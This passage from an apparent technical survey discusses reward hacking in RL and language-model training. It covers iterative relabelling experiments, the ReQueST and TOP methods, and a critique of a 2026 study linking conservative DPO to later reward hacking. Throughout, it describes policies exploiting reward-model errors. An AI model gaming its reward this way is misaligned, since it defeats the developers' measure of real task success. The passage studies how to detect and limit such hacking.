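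Relabelling helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the comparison of ways to combine the labels, the fourth-round policies kept positive gold scores at large distances. But the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and every design still showed some reward hacking after four. In each round, the reward model's scores matched the gold model's more closely at first, then diverged again as the policy moved beyond the labelled responses.

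Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, averaging and the min rule both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they performed nearly as well as training on all the labels.

A min rule over models from different rounds can keep the score of a good discovery too low. If the first-round model scores B at 0.1, the minimum stays at or below 0.1 even after labellers have shown that B is worth 4. The round in the table above avoids this because the developer refits all five models to the new labels.

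Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new labels. Continued training had made the policy's responses less varied, which left it less able to recover. A better reward model may not repair a policy that has started hacking, so developers should keep a copy from before that point.

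These results probably overstate how well relabelling works with human labellers, because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores. The experiment also used ordinary samples from the policy, not samples chosen by an optimistic rule. It therefore supports the refitting step but doesn't test optimistic labelling combined with cautious deployment.

### Asking about behaviour before it happens

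Labellers can usually read a bad answer safely, but it may be unsafe to let a robot or software agent carry out a bad plan so that someone can rate it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this risk by asking people to judge behaviour that hasn't occurred.

Their method, ReQueST, first learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. It then uses this model to construct four kinds of hypothetical behaviour:

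- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far

A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models learn from these labels. The agent acts only after this process ends.

In the running example, querying for disagreement would select B, while querying for high predicted reward would select C, which has the highest average score. The second kind of query can therefore find errors that all the models share, if the user recognizes them.

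Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite corner. During training the agent started near the goal, so older methods that collected feedback only on real behaviour rarely encountered the trap. Their reward models wrongly predicted that moving past the goal towards the trap was good. In the test, the agent started near the trap. Agents trained with the older methods failed 75% of the time, while the ReQueST agent never entered the trap.

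The task was built to favour hypothetical questions, but ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game where training and test conditions were the same. In both tasks, a program with access to the true reward simulated the user, and each result came from only three runs.

Real people may find hypothetical behaviour hard to judge, especially when it looks unrealistic. ReQueST has a setting that trades realism against informativeness. The navigation task needed unrealistic examples, while car racing worked best with realistic ones. The method also needs data to learn how the environment behaves. Reddy and colleagues collected this data by taking random actions, which could be dangerous outside a simulation, but they suggest using safe demonstrations instead.

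### Adjusting the degree of optimism during training

Another approach is to change the degree of optimism as training proceeds. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for simulated robots. Two networks, called critics, estimate the future reward of each action, and the method (TOP) combines them as

$$\tilde q = \bar q + b\,\sigma$$

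where q̄ is their average and σ measures their disagreement. Before each attempt at the task, a bandit algorithm chooses between b = −1 and b = 0. If the robot earns more than on the previous attempt, the chosen value becomes more likely.

If two critics estimate 10 and 6, b = 0 gives 8 and b = −1 gives about 5.2, which is below both estimates. Moskovitz and colleagues call b = 0 optimistic because averages of learned estimates tend to be too high in this setting. In reward-model terms, TOP switches between the mean rule and a strongly pessimistic one, and never adds a bonus for disagreement.

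The table shows average rewards over ten runs on five of the seven tasks in one set of experiments. TD3 is a standard method that uses the lower of two critics' estimates. QR-TD3 adds the more detailed reward estimates that TOP also uses, so it is the fairer comparison for TOP.

| Task | TD3 | QR-TD3 | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
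| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,560 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,336 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,899 |

TOP also led QR-TD3 on the other two tasks. When Moskovitz and colleagues fixed b throughout training, b = 0 did better on HalfCheetah and b = −1 on Hopper. TOP matched the better fixed setting on each, so its main advantage was that nobody had to know the right setting beforehand. The best setting also seemed to change during training. On Ant, TOP grew more pessimistic until about halfway through, then more optimistic.

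Later methods balance optimism and pessimism differently. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures how much the critics overestimate and corrects the degree of pessimism after every training step, whereas TOP gets one signal per attempt. Its method did better than TOP's bandit on three control tasks. The paper also found that the bandit could miss a useful moderate level of pessimism, because short-term gains in reward poorly predicted how well the robot would learn in the long run. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses optimism and pessimism at the same time, choosing the agent's policy optimistically and an imagined opponent's policy pessimistically.

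This approach is hard to transfer to language models because TOP's bandit learns from the true reward of each attempt. If it learned from a reward model's score instead, it would favour whichever setting raised that score fastest, even if it did so through reward hacking. An adjustable rule for language models would need regular feedback from people or from checked answers. VPO, the method by Cen and colleagues, doesn't need this feedback to choose between optimism and pessimism because the developer makes that choice in advance.

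### Can caution beforehand make hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking in the online training that followed. They trained a 14B language model on fixed preference data with direct preference optimization, using three values of β, the coefficient that keeps the policy close to the reference. They then optimized each version against the average score of three small reward models and measured its accuracy on school maths problems.

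Their measure of damage compares the reward models' score with accuracy, after dividing each by the size of its starting value. It adds up the gap over training, counting only periods when the scaled score is higher.

| β in offline training | Damage | Entropy before online training | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | about 0.81–0.82 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | about 0.81–0.82 | 2.03 |
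| 2.379 | 145.8 | about 0.81–0.82 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a large β makes the policy's output less varied, and that the policy then quickly finds the reward models' weak spots during online training. But entropy, which measures this variety, was almost identical in the three versions, and the most conservative version even gained a little during online training. Its responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other versions, which doesn't fit the idea that it had moved away from that data.

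The theory offered for the first step supports the opposite conclusion. The paper states that entropy never rises as β grows, but its proof shows the reverse. If the reference policy produces varied responses, a policy kept close to it will too.

The damage figures are also weak evidence. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation as statistically significant, but three values have only six possible orders, so chance alone would produce this one a sixth of the time. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning accuracy was ahead of the reward models' score on this scale. For the smallest β, the gap reached about −3 million. This probably comes from dividing by a starting accuracy of zero plus a tiny constant. A measure that can produce such values is a poor basis for comparing 31 with 146.

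The experiment also did not isolate the effect of offline training. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy during online training grew with β too, so the three versions differed in both stages. Any effect could have come from either stage or from the combination.

Even if this result were solid, it would be weak evidence about pessimistic ensembles. Keeping a policy close to the reference is a different kind of caution from using a min rule, and Sahoo and colleagues used the mean rule online in all three conditions, so no condition penalized disagreement. To test the min rule, they would have to start online training from the same policy each time, keep the penalty fixed, and change only how the three scores are combined.
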